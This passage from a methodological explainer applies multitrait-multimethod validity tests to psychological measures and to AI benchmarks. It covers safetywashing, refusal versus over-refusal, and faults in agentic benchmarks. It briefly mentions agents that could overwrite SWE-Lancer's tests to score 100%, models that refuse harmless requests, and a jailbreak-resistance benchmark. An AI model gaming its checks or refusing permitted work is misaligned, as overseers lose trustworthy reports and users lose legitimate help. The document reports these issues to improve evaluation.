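where the method effect is whatever a method adds to a particular person's scores, such as a readiness to agree with any statement. Let the scores, traits and method effects all have a standard deviation of 1, and let the traits be unrelated to the method effects. The trait then accounts for a share *t*² of the variance in scores, and the method for a share *m*². If all the tests have the same *t* and *m*, three kinds of correlation follow, where τ is the correlation between traits A and B and μ is the correlation between the effects of methods 1 and 2.

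| Scores compared | Expected correlation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | t² + m²μ | .57 |
| Different traits, same method | t²τ + m² | .51 |
| Different traits, different methods | t²τ + m²μ | .22 |

Subtracting the last row from each of the others gives

m²(1 − μ) = .51 − .22 = .29

t²(1 − τ) = .57 − .22 = .35

As long as τ and μ aren't negative, the method accounts for at least 29% of the variance and the trait for at least 35%. The remaining .22 could come from related traits, related methods or both.

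Campbell and Fiske point out this ambiguity in real data from verbal and pictorial tests of people's knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts. Scores that shared neither subject nor question type still correlated at .47 on average. The average correlation was .56 between scores on the same subject and .64 between scores from the same question type. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, which matches the result of dividing .47 by the average reliability of .77. He attributed about 21% to question type and 12% to subject.

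The general factor might be practical ability, perhaps from experience in industrial workshops, or skill at multiple-choice tests, since both kinds of question used that format. Campbell and Fiske concluded that nobody could interpret the factor without testing less similar traits by less similar methods.

### What real matrices looked like

Campbell and Fiske reprinted many matrices from published research, and most did badly. The table compares three of them, averaging the correlations where a study had several of one kind.

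| Study | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, same method | Different traits, different methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley: four traits of schoolchildren | .13 | .70 for peer ratings, .27 for word association | .10 |
| Anderson: hunger and thirst in rats | .48 for hunger, .33 for thirst | .54 for the obstruction box, .87 for the activity wheel | .33 |
| Thorndike: social intelligence and mental alertness | .28 for social intelligence, .48 for mental alertness | .42 | .33 |

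Truman Kelley's data include the courtesy ratings from the first section, along with ratings of honesty, poise and school drive. Children who rated a classmate as courteous also tended to rate the classmate as honest (.74) and hard-working (.76). These correlations are nearly as high as the ratings' reliabilities, so the children barely distinguished between the traits. Only school drive met the second criterion, and its ratings correlated just .16 with the word-association test.

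E. E. Anderson measured rats' drives with an activity wheel and an obstruction box, in which a rat has to cross a barrier to reach what it wants. Hunger and thirst correlated at .87 in the wheel, about as high as the reliabilities of the two measures (.83 and .92) allowed. The wheel therefore ranked the rats in almost the same order whether they were hungry or thirsty, presumably because some rats run more than others whatever they lack. Thirst failed the second criterion, but hunger still met it, since its correlation of .48 between the box and the wheel was higher than any correlation it had with a different drive in the other apparatus.

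Robert Thorndike's 1936 study tested whether social intelligence is distinct from general mental ability by correlating the parts of a social intelligence test with those of a mental alertness test. Campbell and Fiske arranged six of these parts as two traits measured by three methods: memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The social intelligence parts (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising people's mental states) correlated with one another at only .30, .23 and .31. Their correlations with mental alertness were higher on average even when the method differed, so the data did not support treating social intelligence as a separate trait.

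Campbell and Fiske then rearranged the same correlations, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as the methods. Comprehension (.48) and vocabulary (.47) now showed some validity, but memory (.31) did not. Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the tester wants to measure. For example, acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, is a source of error in an anxiety questionnaire but the trait being measured in a study of acquiescence.

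The best data they found came from 124 students of clinical psychology, who rated themselves and their three teammates on 22 traits after living together for six days. Staff also rated the students. For assertiveness, teammates' ratings correlated at .46 with students' own ratings and at .71 with staff ratings. But the staff had seen the other ratings before making their own, so their ratings weren't independent of the teammates'.

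Even assertiveness did not fully pass. Students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at .48 with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness, slightly more than with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness. With 124 students, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about .07, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Campbell and Fiske's criteria do not formally account for chance differences.

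When a matrix shows no convergence, Campbell and Fiske advise considering three explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait is not a single thing. In the last case, the tester may need to change the theory instead of the test.

### Factor models and why they often fail

Later researchers tried to replace these comparisons with a statistical model. They described each score as a combination of trait, method and error, as in the equation above, but let every test have its own *t* and *m*. Software then searches for the values that best reproduce the whole matrix. If the search works, the values show how much of each test's variance comes from the trait.

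The fullest version lets the traits correlate with one another and the methods with one another. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that many experts see this version as the ideal, but that it often gives unusable results. Sometimes the software fails to reach a solution or gives a negative error variance, which is impossible. This happens even when researchers simulate the data from the model itself.

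The simplified model above shows one reason. It has four unknowns (*t*², *m*², τ and μ) but only three different correlations to estimate them from. All the solutions in this table fit .57, .51 and .22 equally well.

| Assumption | Share from trait (t²) | Share from method (m²) | Correlation between traits (τ) | Correlation between methods (μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods are unrelated | 57% | 29% | .39 | 0 |
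| Both are somewhat related | 45% | 41% | .22 | .29 |
| Traits are unrelated | 35% | 51% | 0 | .43 |

Adding the reliabilities doesn't help, because trait and method together account for 86% of the variance in every row. Real tests differ in their *t* and *m*, which gives the software more information. But if the differences are small, very different solutions will fit almost equally well, and random error in the data can determine which one fits best.

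Researchers often avoid the problem by simplifying the model. They can assume that the methods are unrelated, leave out one method factor, or represent method effects as correlated errors. The software is then more likely to reach an answer, but the answer depends partly on the simplification. In the example, assuming unrelated methods would give a trait share of 57%, even if the true share were 35%. Marsh and colleagues report that even experts disagree about which model to use.

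### A return to comparing correlations

Marsh and colleagues propose going back to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, with three changes. Researchers would measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, so that a model can remove random error before they compare the correlations. They would then formally test whether one group of correlations is higher than another. They would also treat traits and methods in the same way, because a supposed method is often interesting in its own right.

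The paper demonstrates this with data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The traits were self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, aspirations and achievement. Five school subjects (mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science and biology) took the place of methods. The correlations averaged .43 for the same trait in different subjects, .39 for different traits in the same subject, and .15 for different traits in different subjects.

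The .43 is much higher than the .15, so the second criterion is clearly met on average. The difference between .43 and .39 is statistically significant, but with so many students, even a difference too small to matter could be. For a researcher who wants to distinguish the subjects, .39 measures convergence and should exceed .43, so the numbers fail a test that they pass when .43 measures convergence.

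Averages can hide important exceptions. Correlations between achievement in different subjects ranged from .68 to .82. This is strong convergence if achievement is the trait of interest, but it also means that the tests barely distinguished a student's achievement in physics from their achievement in chemistry. Self-concept in mathematics correlated at .58 with achievement in mathematics, but the corresponding correlation for biology was only .29. Models that only add a trait effect to a method effect can miss differences like these.

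This approach doesn't divide each score into trait and method, so it avoids unstable estimates but doesn't explain the .15 correlation that remains when both trait and subject differ. Scores for every trait except achievement came from students' answers to similarly worded questions. The model allowed for parallel and negative wording, but a general tendency to give favourable answers could still have raised those correlations. A tester who suspects this would need another source of information, such as teachers' ratings.

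### Why a single cut-off is not enough

A simpler rule treats two tests as measuring different traits whenever they correlate below a fixed limit, such as .85, but this can fail. In Thorndike's data, the parts of the social intelligence test correlated with the matching parts of the mental alertness test at only .31 to .48, below almost any such limit. However, the social intelligence parts correlated even less with one another, which suggests that they did not measure a common trait.

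The result also depends on whether the tester corrects for random error. In Kelley's data, peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, which is below .85. Correcting for their reliabilities (.82 and .80) raises the correlation to .91.

A fixed limit can also lead researchers to merge traits they should keep apart. In Marsh and colleagues' data, self-concept and intrinsic motivation in the same subject correlated at .77 on average, so they would count as one trait under a limit of .75. But self-concept correlated at .33 on average with achievement in the same subject, and intrinsic motivation at only .16, so someone studying achievement would have good reason to separate them.

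Campbell and Fiske thought summary statistics were neither necessary nor appropriate at the time. How high a correlation should be depends on how closely the traits are related in theory. They wanted psychologists to use the matrix to decide which methods to replace and which concepts to define better. They also warned that the matrix can only show that a test differs from tests of the other traits included in it. A test of social poise might be easy to distinguish from one of artistic interests but hard to distinguish from one of leadership.

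### The dispute over the race Implicit Association Test

The difficulty of separating traits from methods matters for the race Implicit Association Test (IAT), which many people have taken online. The test measures how quickly people sort faces and words. Someone who is faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words is scored as preferring white people. Supporters see the test as a measure of attitudes that people may not report when asked.

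In 2018 Yoav Bar-Anan and Michelangelo Vianello published a multitrait-multimethod study of attitudes to race, politics and the self. Their model included separate factors for implicit and explicit attitudes, and a method factor for all the indirect tests. Ulrich Schimmack, a critic of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), objects to this method factor in *Open Communication about the invalidity of the race IAT*. The factor had almost no effect on the race IAT (a loading of .11) or on a shorter version of the test (.02). The two tests correlated at .52, of which the method factor explained only .11 × .02, or about .002. The model therefore attributed nearly all of the correlation to attitudes.

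Schimmack reanalysed the race data alone and compared two models. In the first, which had no method factor, the implicit attitude accounted for about 43% of the variance in race IAT scores. The second added a factor for method variance shared by the IAT and its variants, and the figure fell to 22%. The second model also fitted the data better, and the difference was statistically significant.

By Schimmack's account, Bar-Anan and Vianello replied that identifying method variance requires several traits, so he could not do it by analysing one attitude at a time. They also criticised him for leaving out some measures and for using a modern racism scale as an indicator of political orientation without explaining why. He answered that their method factor was so weak that removing it changed almost nothing, and that dropping the racism scale made no difference either.

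Bar-Anan and Vianello are right about the design, because with only one attitude, a factor shared by the IAT and its variants could be either method variance or some part of racial attitudes that only these tests detect. The better fit shows that these tests have something extra in common, but not what it is. Schimmack also has a point, because a method factor that covers every attitude and every indirect test can miss method effects that are specific to a few of them. For example, if familiarity with the faces affected only the race tests, the 2018 model could count that effect as part of the attitude.

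Under either estimate, a person's score is a poor guide to their attitude. Suppose that scores and attitudes are normally distributed and that someone scores one standard deviation above average. If the attitude accounts for 22% of the variance in scores, there is about a 30% chance that this person's attitude is below average. At 43%, the chance is still about 19%. Schimmack wants the website that offers the test to tell visitors not to attach any meaning to their scores. Both models support at least a strong warning.

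### Is validity a pattern of correlations?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that psychologists have made validity too complicated and based it too much on correlation. By their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because higher temperatures make mercury expand, whatever else its readings correlate with.

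Two variables can easily correlate without either causing the other. Among primary-school children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Including arithmetic in the matrix would probably reveal the problem, since shoe size would correlate with arithmetic too. But researchers can use a matrix to detect only the rival explanations that its traits and methods can separate.

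A test can also respond well to an attribute but correlate weakly with other tests of it if the people in the sample hardly differ on that attribute. Campbell and Fiske advised against using such samples. On the causal definition, the test is just as valid in these samples, but the evidence for its validity is weaker.

The matrix still provides evidence despite this objection. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) distinguishes validity from *validation*, the work of finding out whether a test is valid. The difference is like that between a true belief and a justified one. Campbell and Fiske's criteria belong to validation because they help rule out method effects as an explanation of the scores. When a tester can change the attribute itself, doing so gives more direct evidence of causation than correlations across people do.

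The other half of the definition, that the attribute must exist, is harder to satisfy. *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* (McCullough, 2017) points out that a device can't measure a trait that isn't there. But *Measuring the Nonexistent* (Zhao, 2023) argues that scientists often assess the validity of tests while doubting whether what they measure is real. Zhao would start with practical validation work and assume that an attribute exists only when that assumption is scientifically useful. A matrix can be used under either view. Thorndike's results were a reason to doubt social intelligence as measured by that test, and he could reach them without first deciding whether social intelligence existed.

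### Valid for what?

Larroulet Philippi accepts that causation matters but argues that whether a test is valid also depends on its purpose. Requiring *all* variation in the attribute, and *only* that variation, to affect the results would be too strict, because an intelligence test has a limited number of questions and so misses small differences, and mood and motivation also affect scores. Requiring only that *some* variation in the attribute affects the results would be too lenient. If intelligence slightly raises income, and income affects how much people travel, a survey of holiday travel would count as a valid intelligence test.

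Borsboom and colleagues could reply that the travel survey is valid but very poor. Larroulet Philippi doubts that it is useful to call such a survey valid, because researchers call a test valid to indicate that others can rely on it. He also argues that we can't always rank tests from worse to better without knowing what they are for.

Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are depressed. One test identifies all 100 but wrongly labels 360 of the others as depressed. Another identifies only 60 but wrongly labels nobody. The first is better for ruling depression out, because nobody who tests negative is depressed. The second is better for choosing patients for a trial of a risky drug, because everybody who tests positive is depressed. A standard measure of causal strength adds the share of depressed people a test identifies to the share of other people it correctly labels as not depressed,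 then subtracts 1. Both tests score 0.6, so the measure can't be used to choose between them.

The same questionnaire can also suit one study but not another. The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale has 17 questions, some of them about sleep. Under certain conditions, researchers can use it to find out whether depression is more common in one region than another. But a drug that helps people sleep without treating their depression would improve their scores, so researchers using the scale in a trial could mistake a sleeping pill for an antidepressant.

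This affects which traits a tester should put in the matrix. If a depression scale will be used in a trial of a drug that might cause drowsiness, the matrix should include sleep quality, measured both by questionnaire and by a device that records sleep. If scores on the scale correlate more strongly with sleep quality than with a clinician's judgement of depression, the scale is a poor choice for that trial. A matrix that compared depression only with an unrelated trait, such as artistic interests, would not reveal this problem, even if the scale met all four criteria.

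## Testing AI benchmarks

Benchmark authors can use the multitrait-multimethod design too, with AI models taking the place of people:

| Psychological study | Benchmark study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Model | One version of Llama |
| Test | Benchmark | GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems |
| Trait | Concept that the authors claim to measure | Reasoning |
| Method | Scoring format | Multiple choice |

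If GSM8K and a set of law-school admission questions both measure reasoning, they should rank models in a similar order. Their rankings should be less similar to those from a benchmark of something else, such as social bias.

Few benchmark authors test validity thoroughly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 53% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, but this evidence could be just an argument, for example that the tasks came from real programming work. About 35% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, which is the closest the review came to recording a convergent test. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing scores. The reviewers did not record whether papers compared their benchmark with benchmarks of a different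 concept. The percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

### Safety scores that track general ability

A safety benchmark should measure something other than how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks do this, using 26 chat models. They first calculated the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most) of 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. It captured about 71% of the variance, so they used it as a capability score.

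They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. A rank correlation compares only how two measures order the models. If two benchmarks rank four models the same way except that the middle two are swapped, their rank correlation is .8. In this table, a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
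| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | .79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | .33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for attacks | −.86 |

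The capability score captures 71% of the variance, so a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about √.71, or .84. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench therefore track capability about as closely as ordinary capability benchmarks do. Ren and colleagues found high correlations with capability in around half of the safety benchmarks they studied. A developer can raise scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the increase as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

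The scoring rule alone can cause this problem. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, for example. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. An overconfident model that is always 100% confident and right 95% of the time scores much better, at 0.05. Ren and colleagues found that models' calibration by Brier score correlated at .955 with their accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while a measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy correlated with MMLU accuracy at .20.

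Ren and colleagues don't consider WMDP prone to safetywashing, because more capable models get worse safety scores on it. But discriminant validity depends on the size of a correlation, regardless of its sign. WMDP's safety scores correlate with capability at −.86, so they rank models in roughly the reverse order of a capability test.

They also point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. Finding out whether the remaining safety benchmarks measure anything in particular requires comparing them with one another.

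### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues made that comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. The models with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters.

To decide which benchmarks should agree, they gave the same label to benchmarks whose authors described them as measuring similar things. For benchmarks from HELM, a large existing collection, they used HELM's categories where possible. This produced four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias). For example, they labelled both a benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" as safety detection.

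The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four were saturated, meaning that the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the range of possible scores. The other four ranked models largely by how well they followed formatting instructions. In one of these, bAbI, models were instructed to answer with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north". On those questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

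Desai and colleagues found the formatting problems by comparing their rankings of three models with HELM's. The average rank correlation was .25 for the four faulty benchmarks and .74 for the ten others that the studies shared. The models' answers are better evidence that the four benchmarks were faulty, because a rank correlation among only three models can only be 1, .5, −.5 or −1 when there are no ties.

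Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks and averaged the correlations within and between concepts. Models from one family often share training data and methods, so their scores are not independent. The team therefore resampled whole families instead of single models to estimate the uncertainty.

### Which benchmarks agreed

Capability benchmarks with the same label generally agreed, but the average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was .29 lower. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative.

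The capability benchmarks failed the divergent test instead. Summarization was distinct from the other capabilities, but among the rest, two benchmarks of different capabilities correlated as highly on average as two benchmarks of the same capability. A model's rank on a reasoning benchmark therefore predicted its rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning benchmark.

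Total scores can hide differences in which questions a model gets right, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers on 37 of the benchmarks. They used a formula from educational testing that gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit above it has a 73% chance. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted the formula twice, once giving each model a single ability and once giving it a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers and checked which version predicted the hidden answers better.

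The measure of prediction was the AUC, the chance that the formula rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, using separate abilities for them should hardly raise the AUC.

| Benchmarks compared | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | .012 |
| Same safety concept | .032 |
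| Knowledge and knowledge | .002 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | .016 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | .011 |
| Over-refusal and over-refusal | .010 |
| Refusal and refusal | .021 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | .062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge helped less (.011) than separating two reasoning benchmarks from each other (.016), so individual answers provided no more evidence than total scores that reasoning and knowledge are different abilities.

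The clearest separation was between refusal and over-refusal. Refusal benchmarks contain harmful requests, which a model should decline. Over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that may look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. They work as a negative control because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal score but the worst possible over-refusal score. Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −.42.

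This does not show that the benchmarks measure two unrelated traits, since a general readiness to refuse would raise one score and lower the other. The one-ability formula cannot represent such a trait, because in it more ability always raises the chance of a good answer on both benchmarks. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores for this reason before comparing them with capability. If they didn't also reverse the over-refusal scores, some of the .062 gain may come from the direction of scoring.

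Evaluating refusals requires scores on both harmful and harmless requests. Suppose one model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and 5%. The first model would rank higher on harmful requests alone, but the second is much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that some bias benchmarks had low correlations with capability, which made the benchmarks seem sound. In the 2026 data, bias benchmarks often have low correlations with one another too, so they can't all be good measures of a single property called bias.

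Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to benchmarks of other safety concepts. But the average difference was only .04, which is weak evidence that these safety benchmarks measure capability instead of safety.

### Concept or scoring format?

Several bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. Desai and colleagues tested these for method effects by treating each demographic group as a trait and each benchmark as a method. The average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was .72 higher than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. This gap is larger than the corresponding gap in Kelley's peer ratings of schoolchildren. A model's gender-bias score thus depended far more on the choice of benchmark than a measure of gender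 bias should.

A regression on the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal predicted how strongly each pair correlated from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a reference, and free answers graded by another AI model. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for sharing a concept. When the regression distinguished only between model-graded benchmarks and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

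The second result is weaker than it looks, because format and concept largely overlap in this sample. AI models graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so two benchmarks with the same format were usually either both about refusal or both about capability. The coefficient for concept therefore depended largely on whether reasoning benchmarks agreed better with each other than with comprehension benchmarks. Among these capability benchmarks, sharing a concept made little difference.

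The one exception is the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, which Desai and colleagues labelled as refusal. It ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal benchmarks, and its scores correlated at .50 with those on the law-school admission questions. But this is a single benchmark, and choosing between two options may require a different skill from declining a request. A better test would score each refusal and reasoning task in several formats.

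### A bias benchmark that resembles a reasoning test

In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from this information. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues suspected that accuracy on BBQ measures reasoning more than bias, and tested this with a simple statistic:

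average correlation with reasoning benchmarks − average correlation with other bias benchmarks

They ignored the signs of the correlations because a strong negative correlation also indicates a close relationship. The result was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy was closer to reasoning. As a check, they applied the same test to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, which was much closer to its own concept than to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension (−0.52 to −0.62).

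Another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, correlated more strongly with tests of knowledge than with other tests of bias, by 0.14. In this benchmark, models predict people's incomes from details such as age, education, race and gender, and they get worse scores if their predictions differ more between groups. Greater knowledge of real inequality may lead a model to make more unequal predictions and so seem more biased.

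The BBQ result is better evidence that BBQ accuracy does not measure bias than that it measures reasoning. Bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that almost any of them that requires some ability could agree more with reasoning benchmarks. Reasoning and knowledge were also hard to separate, so BBQ accuracy may reflect general ability instead of reasoning specifically.

Ren and colleagues' data suggest a possible source of the problem. BBQ has ambiguous questions, like the one about the gym, and others whose answers are in the passage. Scores on the second kind correlated with capability at .77, while scores on the ambiguous kind correlated at −.37. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both kinds. The resemblance to reasoning may therefore come mainly from questions that test ordinary reading. Repeating the analysis for each kind of question would test this.

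Developers use BBQ accuracy to describe new models. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The result of 0.15 does not apply to BBQ's separate bias score.

### Removing general ability

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may drive performance on many benchmarks and so hide differences between concepts. They suggest removing the first principal component in future work. If two benchmarks each correlate at g with general ability and at r with one another, the correlation that remains after removing it is

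(r − g²) / (1 − g²)

Suppose that every benchmark correlates at .9 with general ability (g), that two reasoning benchmarks correlate at .85 with each other, and that a reasoning benchmark correlates at .80 with a knowledge benchmark. Removing general ability lowers the last two correlations to .21 and −.05, which widens the gap between them from .05 to .26. Reasoning and knowledge could therefore still be partly separate, even though they look the same in the original rankings.

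The range of models also affects the correlations, as the range of people did for the peak flow meters. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and an unrelated skill specific to that benchmark, and the specific skill has a standard deviation of 5 points. Two benchmarks then correlate at .90 if general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points, but at only .26 in a group of leading models where it is 3 points. The models in Desai and colleagues' study differ enormously in size, which probably raised the correlations among capability benchmarks. Anyone who wants to distinguish between leading models should also calculate the correlations between benchmarks using those models alone.

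Model age seems to matter less. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The ninth, the check on OR-Bench, had the same direction in both groups but was no longer statistically significant with half as many models.

### Broad labels and composite scores

Benchmarks with the same label may correlate weakly even when none of them is faulty, because their developers meant different things by the same word or because the label is too broad. Desai and colleagues' "unsafe behaviour" covers both hazardous knowledge and sycophancy, and a model could easily have one without the other. They also count TruthfulQA as a knowledge benchmark, whereas Ren and colleagues treat it as a safety benchmark and criticise it for tracking capability.

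Some measures combine parts that need not be related. Desai and colleagues give the example of the APGAR score, which doctors use to summarise a newborn's condition by adding up ratings of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. A low correlation between heart rate and skin colour would not make the total invalid, because the score summarises five things that matter rather than estimating one underlying trait. A safety score that combines privacy with resistance to jailbreaks could be the same kind of composite.

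Weak correlations can still be a problem despite the comparison with APGAR. Two measures of heart rate should agree, and so should two benchmarks of whether models leak email addresses. Researchers who build a composite can test each part against other measures of that part. They should also say in advance that it is a composite and justify each part's weight, because otherwise they could explain away any disagreement afterwards.

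### Agents that do nothing

Correlations between benchmarks can miss faults that a simple control reveals. In τ-bench, an AI agent plays a customer service worker who can look up and change bookings. The benchmark compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct one. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database.

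Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, slightly fewer than the agent that does nothing.

An agent that does nothing compares even better with real agents on reliability. The README for *τ-bench* also lists how often agents pass the same airline task in all four attempts. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet does so for 22.5% of tasks and one using GPT-4o for 20%, although they pass 46% and 42% of single attempts. The agent that does nothing should pass the same 38% of tasks every time.

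The benchmark's README now recommends a successor, τ²-bench, which includes code fixes. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026 and marked the original version as outdated. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. The reasons for exclusion include wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Correcting answer keys would not necessarily have removed the 19 tasks in the original set that an agent could pass by doing nothing, so anyone using a corrected version should first run the do-nothing agent on it.

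Some impossible tasks are worth keeping because they catch agents that break the rules. Reporting separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would be better than removing them all. The do-nothing agent would then score 100% on the impossible tasks and zero on the rest. The benchmark could also require agents to tell the customer why the change isn't allowed.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks and found that seven had problems with their tasks and seven with how they judged success. These are some of the other faults:

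| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents could overwrite the tests that checked their work | An agent could score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 percentage points too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer), Chrome section | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 percentage points too low for one agent |

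Detecting the fault in OSWorld requires a positive control, such as a program that carries out a correct solution to each task. If the program fails a task, the fault is in the benchmark. A do-nothing agent would not have revealed the fault, because it would have failed the broken tasks anyway.

### Steps for a benchmark author

Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, so anyone who builds a new benchmark can compare it with the ones they used without rerunning those. Collecting the data took about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 graphics processors.

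1. **Write down the predictions.** State what the benchmark should measure and whether it is a single property or a composite. List the published benchmarks that should agree with it and those that should not, including at least one that measures a likely rival explanation, such as reasoning for a bias benchmark.
2. **Run the controls.** Submit empty answers, random answers and known correct solutions. If an agent can pass by doing nothing, fix the scoring before continuing.
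3. **Choose models from the published set.** Take them from many families and cover the range of ability that matters in use. If the true correlation is .5, an estimate from 20 independent models has a margin of error of about ±.34, compared with about ±.20 for 53 models. Models from the same family add less information, so the real margins are wider.
4. **Reproduce some published scores.** Run one of the published benchmarks on a few of the chosen models, with the same settings. Any large difference needs explaining before the author can compare the new scores with the published ones.
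5. **Compare the rankings.** Calculate the new benchmark's average correlation with benchmarks of its own concept and with each group of rivals, resampling whole model families to estimate the uncertainty. Then repeat the comparison with general ability removed. The measure of general ability should come only from existing benchmarks, so that the new one doesn't influence it.
6. **Change the format and the wording.** Score some of the same tasks in a second format, and write new versions of others that require the same ability. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the original questions had appeared in their training data.
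7. **Read the wrong answers.** For a sample of them, check whether the model lacked the ability in question or failed for another reason, such as misreading the instructions. If most failures have another cause, revise the tasks and run the comparisons again.

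## Testing tools that examine a model's internal workings, preferences and traits

Unlike most benchmarks, tools that measure which features a network uses internally, what a language model prefers or how agreeable it is have no answer key, so the people who build them depend heavily on the convergent and divergent tests. For tools that examine internal workings, it is useful to run the tool on a second network of the same design whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are random. The random network has learned nothing, so a tool that is supposed to show what a network has learned should give a different result on it.

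### Explanation maps

An *explanation map*, or saliency map, marks the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. One common method calculates how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a network that calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs. Its map consists of the weights w₁ and w₂. If these change from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, the second input becomes the more important one, and the map should show this. A program that outlined the edges in a picture would ignore the weights and produce the same map for every network, but the map might look convincing because the outlines follow the objects.

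Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for saliency maps. In one, the tester randomises the network's weights, in every layer or just one, and checks whether the maps change. In the other, the tester trains a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels, so that a handwritten zero might be labelled "seven", and compares the two networks' maps.

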